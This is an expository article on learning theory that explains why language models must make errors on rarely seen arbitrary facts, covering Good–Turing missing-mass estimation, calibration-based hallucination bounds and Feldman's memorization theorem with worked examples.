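# Statistical lower bounds on errors for facts seen rarely in training

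## Why would rare facts put a floor under a model's errors?

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, includes lower bounds, which are proofs that no learning program's error rate can fall below a certain level. Some recent lower bounds concern facts that follow no pattern and appear in the training data at most once, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. Vitaly Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked whether programs that sort images and other data into categories could be accurate without memorizing unusual examples. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often the programs behind chatbots must produce false statements even if everything in their training text is true.

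### Language models and pretraining

A language model is, in its simplest mathematical description, a probability distribution over text. It assigns a number to every possible document, relatively high for things people are likely to write and close to zero for gibberish. The more familiar picture of a program that predicts the next word describes the same object, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each taken given the words before it:

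p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The same probabilities can therefore be used to score how likely a given text is, or to generate new text by drawing each word at random according to its probability. Kalai and Vempala point out that people want different things from these two uses. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes, unprompted, that a particular woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday is almost certainly wrong.

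Developers obtain the distribution through pretraining, the first stage of building a model. They collect a large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the probability of that text as high as possible. This produces a base model, which later stages of training turn into an assistant. The text is a finite sample of what people write, but the aim is to predict writing in general, including what the sample lacks. The standard score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each text that occurs. If a model gives a statement zero probability and the statement then appears, the penalty is infinite.

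A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

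### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Large base models seldom misspell words or forget to close a bracket, yet they invent birthdays. Kalai and Vempala explain this by distinguishing systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A systematic fact follows from a learnable rule. Probably nobody had written down that 572 is less than 120,523 before they used it as an example, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still get it right. An arbitrary fact cannot be worked out from other facts. If the training text does not mention what a stranger had for lunch, a model cannot work it out by studying what other people ate.

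OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, makes the same contrast with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labeled photographs. If the labels are instead the pets' birthdays, the program will make errors "no matter how advanced the algorithm", because a pet's photograph doesn't show what day it was born.

A fact must be both arbitrary and rare to cause these errors. No rule yields the name of a country's capital, yet models rarely get capitals wrong, because each one appears many times in the training text. The line between arbitrary and predictable facts is also less clear than the examples suggest. Kalai and Vempala exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, since a learner could learn the habit and predict the next meal. A birthday also stops being arbitrary if another document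 mentions that the person turned forty last Tuesday.

### Lower bounds and irreducible error

Suppose someone must guess a stranger's birthday, and all 365 dates are equally likely. Any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%. This is a lower bound for every method of guessing, because no method has any information about which date is right.

The theorems treat the facts themselves as random because a program can be right about some of them by luck. One that always answers "4 July", for example, is right about everyone born on that day. Feldman averages the error over the possible assignments of true labels, and Kalai and Vempala prove a bound that holds with high probability over a random choice of world and training sample. A program that is lucky in one world is unlucky in most of the others, so it can't rely on luck to keep its error below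 the bound.

Feldman defines the irreducible error as the lowest error any algorithm could achieve given the same training dataset. In the simplest version of his setting, where all labels are correct, the best learner repeats the observed label for every item in the dataset and picks the likeliest label for every other item. All of its remaining error therefore comes from items missing from the dataset. Much of learning theory instead compares a program with the best model in a limited family, such as all networks of a given design. That benchmark can change with model size because a larger family can contain a better model, while Feldman's minimum stays the same.

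A floor that holds for every algorithm also holds for every model size, because Kalai and Vempala's framework defines an algorithm as any procedure that takes in a training corpus and puts out a probability distribution over text. Training a network with a billion parameters and training one with a trillion on the same corpus are two such procedures. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that results at this level of abstraction could also apply to designs that nobody has invented yet. A bigger model may well make fewer errors than a smaller one, because it has more capacity (room in its parameters to store information) and so retains more of the corpus. This brings it closer to the floor, but lowering the floor itself requires changing the data.

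Kalai and Vempala assume rather ideal conditions in their proofs: the training text contains no falsehoods, its documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and each document states at most one fact. This is mostly a strength for a lower bound, since a problem that is hard under ideal conditions will usually be at least as hard under worse ones. But they allow that some messy feature of real text, such as several facts sharing a document, might reduce the errors a model has to make.

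### Calibration

A language model would never state a falsehood if it answered "I don't know" to everything, or if it only repeated documents from an error-free training set. Both models would be very bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining is for. A lower bound on falsehoods therefore needs a condition that excludes such models, and Kalai and Vempala use calibration.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events to which he gives a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that American forecasters gave reliable probabilities in both operational and experimental programs.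 But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still useless. If it rains on a fifth of all days in some city, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Dawid therefore treats calibration as a minimum requirement.

Kalai and Vempala apply the test to language models by counting different wordings of one fact as the same statement. They group statements by the probability that the model gives them. If a model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 1 in 10,000, those statements make up a tenth of its output, and calibration requires them to make up a tenth of real text as well. Because the requirement applies to the group as a whole, the model can pass even though some of the 1,000 may be common in real text while others are false and never occur there. A model that only repeats its training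 set fails, because it gives zero probability to every statement outside that set, and some of those statements appear in real text.

Pretraining should leave a base model roughly calibrated. If the model gave some large group of statements too little probability overall, scaling up that group's probability would improve its training score, so training should already have closed the gap. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise for a weak form of calibration. The argument applies to base models. Later training often disturbs calibration, sometimes to good effect.

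### Ten birthday notices

Imagine a town of fifty people whose newspaper prints birthday notices, always with the correct date. Popular residents get more notices. A learner receives a sample of ten notices.

| Resident | Date in the notice | Notices in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 May | 4 |
| Bruno | 19 November | 3 |
| Chen | 8 February | 1 |
| Dora | 27 August | 1 |
| Emil | 14 June | 1 |
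| 45 others | none | 0 |

A perfect learner, with unlimited memory and computing power, can correctly state when Ada and Bruno were born. It could do so even if one of Ada's notices were missing, because three others give the same date. Einstein's birthday and the capitals of countries also appear repeatedly in real training text.

The learner knows the birthdays of Chen, Dora and Emil just as well, because the newspaper makes no mistakes and one notice is therefore as informative as four. But without Chen's notice, nothing in the other nine would point to 8 February, so the learner has to store that notice to get Chen's birthday right. Feldman calls this label memorization, which means predicting an example's label correctly when the example is in the training data but not when it is left out. An item that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton. Chen's date doesn't help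 the learner predict anyone else's, which may seem like a reason to skip singletons and focus on general patterns.

The perfect learner knows only that each of the other 45 residents has a birthday. The town has 18,250 possible notices (50 people times 365 dates), of which 50 are true. The sample contains five of the true ones, so the learner has never seen the other 18,245, of which 45, or about 1 in 405, are true. If it prints one of the unseen notices at random, it will almost certainly print a falsehood. It can instead abstain, with a response such as "I don't know" in place of a date, and OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable because models can do this.

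If the newspaper is accurate, a model can only state a falsehood by producing a notice that was not in the sample. Das and Srivastava build their analysis on this observation. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate, and show that a model with no innovation cannot hallucinate in this setting. But a good predictor has to innovate. The next notice in the paper may well be for one of the 45, and a model that is to match the paper's output must reserve some probability for that. The right amount to reserve is the missing mass, which is the probability that the next example is an item absent from the training data. No learner can observe the missing mass directly, but the singletons provide an estimate of it, called the Good–Turing estimate. Three of the ten notices are singletons, which suggests that about 30% of future notices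 will be for people not in the sample.

Singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, are used to estimate how much is missing from that data, and the unavoidable errors are about what is missing. Kalai and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that if 20% of birthday facts are singletons, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. People often misread this as saying that the models get the singletons themselves wrong. In the town, a perfect learner makes no errors about Chen, Dora and Emil, the singletons, but it still makes errors about the people missing from the sample. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated learner that reproduces every fact it has seen without error and hallucinates only about the rest. A real network may also garble something it has read once, or even many times, but these errors are in addition to the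 floor and a better network could avoid them.

Feldman proved that accuracy requires memorizing what the learner has seen only once, which applies to residents like Chen. For the 45 strangers, the relevant theorem is from Kalai and Vempala, who proved that calibrated generation produces falsehoods at about the rate of unseen facts.

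## How can a sample show how much it has missed?

In the birthday town, the Good–Turing estimate from ten notices gave a 30% chance that the next notice would be about somebody new. We can estimate how often left-handed residents appear in the town's notices by counting how often they appear in the sample. But *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method always gives an estimate of zero for the residents missing from the sample, because they appear in it zero times.

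A better method is to set one notice aside and pretend that it is the next one to be printed. The notice passes the test if its resident is absent from the other nine. Any of Ada's notices would fail, because three others are about her. When we repeat the test for all ten notices, only Chen's, Dora's and Emil's pass. A notice passes exactly when it is a singleton, so the share that pass is the singleton rate. Statisticians call this procedure leave-one-out estimation, and Feldman and colleagues show that for the missing mass it is the same as the Good–Turing estimate.

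The estimate is much older than language models. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a naturalist who samples N animals and finds n₁ species exactly once. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately n₁/N. Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, and he credits Turing with the underlying formula, which also covers species seen more than once. The species in a sample account for all of its animals, which leaves nothing for the unseen species, so the sample frequencies of the seen ones must be too high overall. If nᵣ species appear r times each, Good estimates the true frequency of such a species as r*/N instead of r/N, where

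r* = (r + 1) · nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

He suggested the same theory for literary vocabulary and chess openings.

### Why singletons measure the missing mass

Suppose that item i has probability pᵢ of turning up in any one draw, and that the sample consists of N independent draws. One draw misses the item with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. If they do, the item adds pᵢ to the missing mass. Summing over all items gives

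expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N

For item i to be a singleton, one draw must hit it and the other N − 1 must miss it. Any of the N draws can be the hit, so the probability is N · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by N, which cancels the N in front:

expected singleton rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

The formulas for the expected singleton rate and the expected missing mass of N examples differ only in the exponent, which is N − 1 for the first and N for the second. The expected singleton rate of N examples therefore equals the expected missing mass of N − 1 examples. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) traces this identity to Good and Turing. It also follows from leave-one-out estimation, which checks whether each example appears among the N − 1 others.

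Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Each term is pᵢ times the probability that item i is a singleton, divided by N. The sum is therefore 1/N times the expected total probability of the singletons, and that total can't exceed 1. So the singleton rate is too high on average, by at most 1/N.

The derivation requires no assumptions about the probabilities or the number of items, which can even be infinite. The estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen items, not which items they are or how many there are. A missing mass of 30% could belong to 45 residents or to 4,500 who are each mentioned a hundred times less often.

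### How far off the estimate can be

The singleton rate and the missing mass are close on average, but a developer has only one corpus. In that corpus, the singleton rate might be unusually high or the missing mass unusually low. A guarantee for a single corpus therefore requires both quantities to stay near their averages.

This is easy to show for the singleton rate. Replacing one example in the sample can create or destroy at most two singletons, so it changes the rate by at most 2/N. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result, a quantity that depends so little on any single draw is rarely far from its average. The missing mass is harder because it adds up items of very different probabilities, and McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, explain that the standard inequalities can't handle such uneven sums. They used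 the fact that each draw can go to only one item (a draw that goes to Ada can't go to Chen) to reduce the problem to one about independent quantities, then proved a bound for those that holds for every distribution.

In the supplement to their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues combine these results with the 1/N bound on the averages, which they take from a paper by McAllester and Schapire from 2000. For any γ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − γ,

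|missing mass − singleton rate| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With a million examples and γ = 0.01, for 99% confidence, the square-root term is 2.42 × √(ln 400 / 1,000,000), or about 0.0059, and the 1/N term adds only a millionth. So if 20% of the examples are singletons, the missing mass almost certainly lies between 19.4% and 20.6%. For the ten birthday notices, the same formula allows an error of almost 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The 30% was a reasonable guess, but ten notices are too few to support it. Guaranteeing an error of at most ten percentage points with the same confidence would take about 3,500 notices.

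Typical errors are smaller than the guarantee suggests. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate, under the least favorable distribution, is between 0.608/N and 0.617/N. With a million examples, the typical error is then about 0.0008. The paper also proves that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 1/(4N), so a better formula could reduce this typical error to 0.0005 at best.

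### A list of 50,000 items

The birthday town is too small to show what happens when a few items are common and very many are rare. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes word frequencies in a text, an item's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. Suppose 50,000 items follow this law exactly and a learner sees 50,000 draws.

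The most common item makes up almost 9% of the draws, or about 4,400 appearances. The item ranked about 4,400th appears once on average, and the lowest-ranked item has only an 8% chance of appearing at all. Ben-Hamou and colleagues list exact formulas for the expected counts. For this sample, the formulas give about 12,720 distinct items, including about 8,520 singletons. The singleton rate is 8,520 out of 50,000, or about 17%.

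The expected missing mass is also about 17%. It belongs to the roughly 37,280 items that never appeared, which are three quarters of the list but so rare that together they account for only about a sixth of future draws. A learner that saw only the sample could not know this, but from the singleton rate it could conclude with 99% confidence that the missing mass was between about 14% and 20%. (Feldman uses the same example to calculate what a learner loses if it fails to memorize its singletons.)

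The missing mass falls to about 2.4% with ten times as many draws, and to about one in a million with a hundred times as many, because by then the sample has covered nearly the whole list. A floor that depends on the missing mass therefore falls a great deal as the data grow, at least when the list of facts is finite.

### Does the floor fall as the corpus grows?

The list of arbitrary facts has no obvious end, because new ones, such as people's birthdays, keep appearing. A common model for such a list is a power law over infinitely many items, in which pᵢ is proportional to i^(−k). The exponent k must be above 1 for the probabilities to have a finite sum.

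A rough calculation shows how the missing mass then behaves. After N draws, the sample has probably caught most items with a probability well above 1/N and missed most of those well below it. The dividing line is where i^(−k) is about 1/N, which is at rank N^(1/k). The total probability of all items beyond some rank m is proportional to m^(1−k). Putting in m = N^(1/k) gives

missing mass ≈ constant × N^(1/k − 1)

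The exponent is negative, so the missing mass shrinks towards zero as N grows. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) prove the relation in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, a survey that extends work Samuel Karlin published in 1967. They also prove that the number of distinct items in the sample and the number of singletons both grow like N^(1/k), and that the share of distinct items that are singletons tends to 1/k rather than zero.

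So there are two ways to express how common singletons are, and they behave very differently. For k = 2, the formulas give these expected values:

| Draws | Distinct items seen | Singletons | Singletons as a share of distinct items | Singletons as a share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 69 | 50% | 0.69% |
| 1 million | 1,380 | 690 | 50% | 0.069% |
| 100 million | 13,800 | 6,900 | 50% | 0.0069% |

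At every size, half of the distinct items the learner has met have appeared only once. But fewer than one future draw in a hundred will be new in the first row, and each hundredfold increase in data reduces that figure tenfold. The singletons make up a shrinking share of the data because most draws go to the common items. Taking the 50% for the missing mass would wrongly imply that half of all future draws will be new, however much data the learner has seen.

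It is easy to confuse the fraction of distinct facts that appear once with the fraction of training examples that are singletons. Kalai and Vempala consider the objection that hardly any fact would appear only once in a corpus the size of the web. They reply, among other things, that under power laws a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once even as datasets grow. That is correct and answers the objection, but it concerns distinct entities. Their bound on hallucination uses the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Similarly, "20% of birthday facts are singletons" has to mean that 20% of the mentions of birthdays in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. If it means that 20% of the people whose birthdays appear have them mentioned only once, the missing mass may be far lower.

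How quickly the floor falls depends heavily on k. With k = 2, halving the missing mass takes four times as much data. With k = 1.1, it takes about 2,000 times as much, and a tenfold increase removes only about a fifth of the missing mass. When k is close to 1, the floor may hardly fall in practice, since nobody can collect 2,000 times the text on the web.

The sample does contain evidence about k. The share of distinct items that are singletons tends to 1/k, so Ben-Hamou and colleagues use it to estimate 1/k. They then use that estimate to predict how many distinct items a sample twice the size would contain. For the middle row of the table, the prediction is about 570 new items from a second million draws. The share is therefore a good guide to how fast the missing mass will fall, even though it can't be used to measure the missing mass itself.

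The middle row also shows a weakness in the error guarantee. At a million draws the guarantee is plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, but the missing mass is only 0.07%, so the guarantee alone would allow anything from zero to nine times the estimate. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2012), in *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails*, therefore asked when the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1. They proved that it does under power laws such as this one, where there are always plenty of singletons to count. It can fail when probabilities fall off much faster. If each item is a thousand times rarer than the one before, for example, then at some sample sizes a learner may well have seen the first few items many times each and the next one never. With no singletons, its estimate is zero although the missing mass is not. The absolute error is tiny, so it matters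 little for a lower bound on mistakes, but it would matter to someone who needs to know the probability of a rare event.

### Dependent draws

All these results assume that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. Good's naturalist can come close to this by sampling animals at random. Text fits the assumption less well. Ben-Hamou and colleagues concede that independence may seem unrealistic even for the words of a sentence, since each word depends on those before it.

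Facts in documents also come in clusters. If the newspaper follows every birthday notice with a report of the party that repeats the date, the second mention isn't independent of the first. The sample will then have fewer singletons than it should, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't account for changes in the source. Children born after the sample closes will have notices in next year's paper, but this year's singletons don't reflect them. The estimate describes the next draw from the old source, so a model used two years after its training data end may have a larger missing mass than its singleton rate.

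### Copied text and deduplication

Copying is an extreme case of dependence. Suppose a website reprints all ten birthday notices, and the learner collects both versions. It now has twenty notices and no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate drops from 30% to zero. Yet the learner knows nothing new, and the newspaper is as likely as before to print a notice about someone the learner hasn't seen. Since much of the web consists of reposts, quotations and mirrored pages, a raw count of singletons in web data could seriously understate how much is missing.

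Developers usually remove duplicates from their training text, which Kalai and Vempala mention as another reason to expect facts that appear only once. If deduplication removes only the website's copies, it restores the original ten notices and the estimate of 30%. But it can also remove original notices. Ada's four notices all give the same name and date, so a program that compares only their text will treat them as copies and keep one. It will also keep only one of Bruno's three. The five remaining notices are all singletons, which raises the estimate to 100%. In the Zipf example, keeping one copy of each item would leave 12,720 examples and a singleton rate of 100%, although the missing mass is still 17%.

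In one sense 100% is the right answer, because the next item in a list without repeats is always new. But such a list is no longer an independent sample from the newspaper, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the paper is to print something new. The useful count would keep separate reports of the same fact and discard copies of a single report. Deduplicating whole documents comes closer to this than deduplicating facts, since two journalists who each mention a mayor's birthday will normally write different articles. Even so, a fact that appears once in the cleaned corpus may have appeared many times in the original text, and the cleaned corpus alone doesn't show which facts these are.

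Any such count also needs a rule for when two examples are the same, since one fact can have many wordings. Feldman and colleagues prove that leave-one-out estimation still works if near matches count as repeats. The fraction of examples that resemble no other example in the sample then estimates the probability that the next example will resemble nothing seen so far. The mean squared error is at most proportional to 1/N for any rule of resemblance, however much the groups of similar items overlap. Their error bound for the probability that the next example will resemble something seen exactly r times has an extra logarithmic term. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) shows that this term is unnecessary. Both papers require the rule to be fixed in advance and the draws to be independent, so neither result corrects for copying.

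### Estimates for one kind of fact

A developer may want the missing mass for birthdays alone, since the sample may cover other kinds of fact much better. The number of singletons that are birthdays, divided by N, estimates the probability that the next example is an unseen birthday. Feldman and colleagues prove that this estimate is as reliable as the ordinary one, provided the category was chosen before anyone looked at the data.

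Choosing the group after seeing the sample can ruin the estimate. Suppose someone reads the ten notices, sees that nobody from Mill Street is among them, and asks for the missing mass of Mill Street. The estimate is zero because there are no singletons from that street, but the street was picked because it was absent from the sample. Feldman and colleagues raise a practical version of the problem, in which a language model declines to answer prompts that fail a filter trained on the same data as the model. The missing mass must then be estimated among the prompts that pass, using data that helped determine which prompts those are. An estimate restricted to those prompts can still be accurate if the filter comes from a sufficiently simple family, or if its final form depends only weakly on the particular sample. Without some such condition, the estimate can fail even when the proportion of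 the sample that passes the filter is accurate.

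## Why must an accurate learner memorize examples it has seen only once?

Storing Chen's birthday, which appeared in one of the ten notices, helps only if the newspaper mentions Chen again. Feldman worked out how much accuracy a learner loses on average by not storing such examples.

Feldman wanted to explain why image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories, seem to memorize some of their training labels. He argued that this memorization is part of what makes them accurate. Classifiers typically get 95–100% of their training images right, even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. Some training images have a wrong label or look like nothing else in the dataset, so a network that gets nearly all of them right has probably memorized some labels. When researchers gave random labels to the images in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, a network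 still learned over 90% of them. Feldman's argument goes against the traditional advice, which is to prevent memorization by penalizing complicated models (regularization), since a label that fits no pattern seems useless for predicting others.

### Atypical cases and outliers

A category such as "bird" includes many subpopulations, like different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these are common and many are rare, so a dataset will contain only one image from some of them.

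Feldman calls a subpopulation atypical if it makes up about 1/n of all images, where n is the number of training images. It should appear about once in the training data and about once in the next n images, so memorizing its one example improves accuracy by about 1/n. An outlier comes from a far rarer subpopulation. It got into the dataset by chance, and another example like it will probably never come up, so memorizing it barely improves accuracy.

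The learner can't tell atypical cases from outliers, because it has seen each of them exactly once. It can only be sure of getting the atypical cases right if it memorizes the outliers too. A gain of 1/n is tiny, but a dataset can contain many thousands of singletons, so the gains can add up to several percentage points.

### The model

Feldman's basic model uses a finite set of items instead of images. No item resembles any other, and each has one correct label. In the birthday town example, the items are residents and the labels are their birthdays.

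The true labels come from a probability distribution that the learner knows. In the case that matters most here, all labels are equally likely and independent of each other, which makes every label an arbitrary fact. To set the frequencies, each item gets a number drawn at random from a known list, and each number is divided by the total so that the frequencies add up to 1. So the learner knows roughly how many items are common and how many are rare, but not which ones. The labels and the frequencies are independent, so an item's label gives no information about how common it is.

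The learner then receives n independent draws (Good's N) with their correct labels and must choose a label for every item, including those it hasn't seen. Its error is the probability that it mislabels the next draw, averaged over all the random choices. It fits a training item if it gives that item its training label.

### The theorem

Feldman's main result, Theorem 2.3, is the inequality

error ≥ optimum + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of items seen ℓ times that the learner doesn't fit)

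The optimum is the irreducible error, and the sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, …, n. If the learner gets an item wrong that appeared three times, that item counts once, in the term for ℓ = 3. If the learner makes random choices, the count is an expected value.

The coefficient τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly ℓ times. An item with frequency α appears exactly ℓ times with a probability proportional to α^ℓ(1 − α)^(n−ℓ). Averaging α over the possible frequencies with these probabilities as weights gives

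τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

where E is the average over the frequencies an item might have. For singletons, τ₁ is therefore the average amount of future error that a learner incurs by getting one of them wrong.

### The proof

Let q(x) be the expected frequency of item x, given everything in the sample. Because frequencies and labels are independent, the learner's expected error on a given sample is

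error = Σ q(x) × (probability that the learner mislabels x)

This sum has one part for the items in the sample and another for the items missing from it. The best possible learner makes no errors on the items in the sample, so the optimum is the sum, over the missing items, of q(x) times the learner's risk of being wrong about x.

Any other learner does at least as badly on the missing items. On the items in the sample, it has an additional error of q(x) for each one it mislabels. Therefore

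error ≥ optimum + Σ q(x) × (probability that the learner mislabels x), summed over the items in the sample

Feldman then grouped the items by how often they appeared and replaced q(x) with τ_ℓ.

A learner can't reduce the optimum without more data, but it can bring the other term in the bound to zero by fitting every example in the sample. This strategy is best whatever the list of frequencies, so the learner doesn't need to know the list.

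### A correction to the coefficient

The last step of Feldman's proof, replacing q(x) with τ_ℓ, is wrong. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) point out in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* that τ_ℓ depends only on how often the item itself appeared, while q(x) can also depend on the counts of the other items. Frequencies must add up to 1, so evidence that one item is very common is also evidence that the others are rarer. The proof treats the other items as fresh draws from the list once one item's frequency is known, but dividing by the total makes all the frequencies depend on one another.

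Their counterexample has three items and three draws. Each item gets weight 1/4 with probability 2/3 and weight 1/2 with probability 1/3. Feldman's formula gives τ₁ ≈ 0.3317, but if one item appears once and another twice, the expected frequency of the singleton is about 0.3302. A learner that mislabels the singleton only in such samples, and is otherwise optimal, has a slightly smaller error than the theorem's lower bound.

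For each sample size n, Assylbekov and Takhanov also construct a list of frequencies for which τ₁ exceeds the correct value by a factor that grows exponentially with n and is about 1,235 at n = 32. This happens only in samples where one of the three items accounts for all but one of the draws. Fewer than one in a thousand samples meet that condition at n = 32, and the claimed and true increases in error both shrink towards zero as n grows.

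The inequality with q(x) is correct, and Assylbekov and Takhanov prove that it cannot be improved, because a learner that guesses optimally on unseen items has exactly this error. Mislabeling an item from the sample therefore always increases the error. They also show that τ₁ equals the expected total frequency of the singletons divided by their expected number, so it is the correct average increase in error per mislabeled singleton. To do better than Feldman's bound, a learner has to concentrate its mistakes in samples where mislabeling singletons adds less error than usual. If it mislabels singletons at the same rate in every sample, each of those mistakes adds exactly τ₁ to the error on average. Feldman's numerical examples for learners that ignore all their singletons therefore still hold after the correction. It is not yet known how far below those figures a more selective learner could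 get on a realistic list of frequencies.

### An example with two frequencies

Feldman illustrates the theorem with a list that contains only two frequencies, 1/n and 1/n², each accounting for half of all draws. For n = 1,000 the expected numbers are:

| | Atypical items | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Singletons among 1,000 draws | 184 | 500 |
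| Total frequency of those singletons | 18.4% | 0.05% |

The 184 comes from the formula for singletons. An item with frequency 1/1,000 appears exactly once in 1,000 draws with probability 0.999^999, or about 0.368. The 684 singletons have a total frequency of about 18.45%, so τ₁ ≈ 0.1845/684 ≈ 0.00027, or 0.27/n.

Suppose there are two equally likely labels. A learner that ignores its singletons and guesses will get half of them wrong, which adds about 9 percentage points to its error. A learner that memorizes all 684 singletons avoids this, although 500 of them are outliers whose labels barely reduce its error. If it could identify the outliers, it could skip them all and add at most 0.05 percentage points to its error.

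The missing mass in this example is about 68%, so even the best learner has an error of about 34%. Standard methods for bounding a learner's error are of little use here because, as Feldman notes, a bound that ignores the list of frequencies must also hold when every singleton is an outlier. Someone who used such a bound to decide how much to memorize would memorize no singletons.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) consider two more extreme cases in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* In the first, n items each have frequency 1/n, so about 37% of the examples are singletons, and every one is worth memorizing. In the second, there are 2ⁿ subpopulations, nearly all exponentially rare, and about half the examples come from these rare subpopulations. A learner could ignore those examples with almost no loss of accuracy if it could identify them,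 but it can't, so it has to treat them like the singletons that matter.

### The cost for Zipf data

Real frequencies vary widely, so Feldman also uses Zipf's law with 50,000 items and 50,000 draws, where about 17% of the examples are singletons. He calculates that τ₁ ≈ 0.47/n, and Good's formula gives the same figure. The sample should contain about 8,520 items that appear once and 2,010 that appear twice, so r* = 2 × 2,010/8,520 ≈ 0.47. A singleton makes up 1/n of the sample, but on average its true frequency is less than half of that, because many singletons are rare items that happened to turn up. The rarest item has a frequency of only about 0.09/n.

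The singletons have a total frequency of about 8% (17% times 0.47). With ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on its singletons is wrong nine times out of ten, so its excess error is about 7%.

Items missing from the sample account for 17% of future draws, and a guess among ten labels is wrong nine times in ten, so the best learner has an error of about 15% (0.17 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15). A learner that also guesses on items it has seen only once has an error of about 22%. With two labels instead of ten, the best learner's error is 8.5%, and guessing on items seen once adds 4 percentage points.

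When labels are arbitrary and the learner guesses on its singletons, its avoidable excess error is about n × τ₁ times the unavoidable optimal error, because the singleton rate nearly equals the missing mass. The factor n × τ₁ is 0.47 for this Zipf list and 0.27 for the list with two frequencies.

### When singletons are not worth memorizing

A high singleton rate doesn't by itself make memorization worthwhile. Suppose half of 1,000 draws come from ten common items and the other half from a billion equally rare ones. About 500 of the examples will be singletons, and the missing mass will be about 50%. But each singleton has a frequency of only 1 in 2 billion, so forgetting all 500 would add less than a millionth to the error. The learner will have to guess on about half of future draws whether or not it memorizes the singletons.

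How much memorization reduces error depends on the share of draws that come from items with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share from items with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Conversely, he proves that if no item has a frequency between some very small number θ and a level somewhat above 1/n, then τ₁ is at most 2θ. With θ = 1/(2n²), ignoring every singleton adds at most 1/n to the error. Zipf's law and other long-tailed distributions in which frequencies decline smoothly have no such gap in frequencies.

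What counts as a rare item can also depend on the task. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) applies the model to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from pictures. Heavy noise makes different subpopulations look alike, so they effectively merge into larger ones, leaving few with a frequency near 1/n. This lowers τ₁, which suggests that memorization helps a diffusion model less on very noisy images than on nearly clean ones. The argument relies on Feldman's original coefficient, so it is best read as a statement about the average error added by not memorizing.

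### Wrong labels

The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. Feldman extends it to datasets with some wrong labels, where the learner should still fit a singleton's label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The extra error from not fitting it is then multiplied by a margin κ, the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative.

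Suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones. A tenth of the replacements are right by chance, so the observed label is right with probability 82%, and each of the other nine labels is right with probability 2%. This makes κ = 0.8. A learner that memorizes every singleton mislabels 18% of them, while a learner that guesses mislabels 90%. In the Zipf example, where singletons account for 8% of future draws, memorizing them all still reduces the error by almost 6 percentage points.

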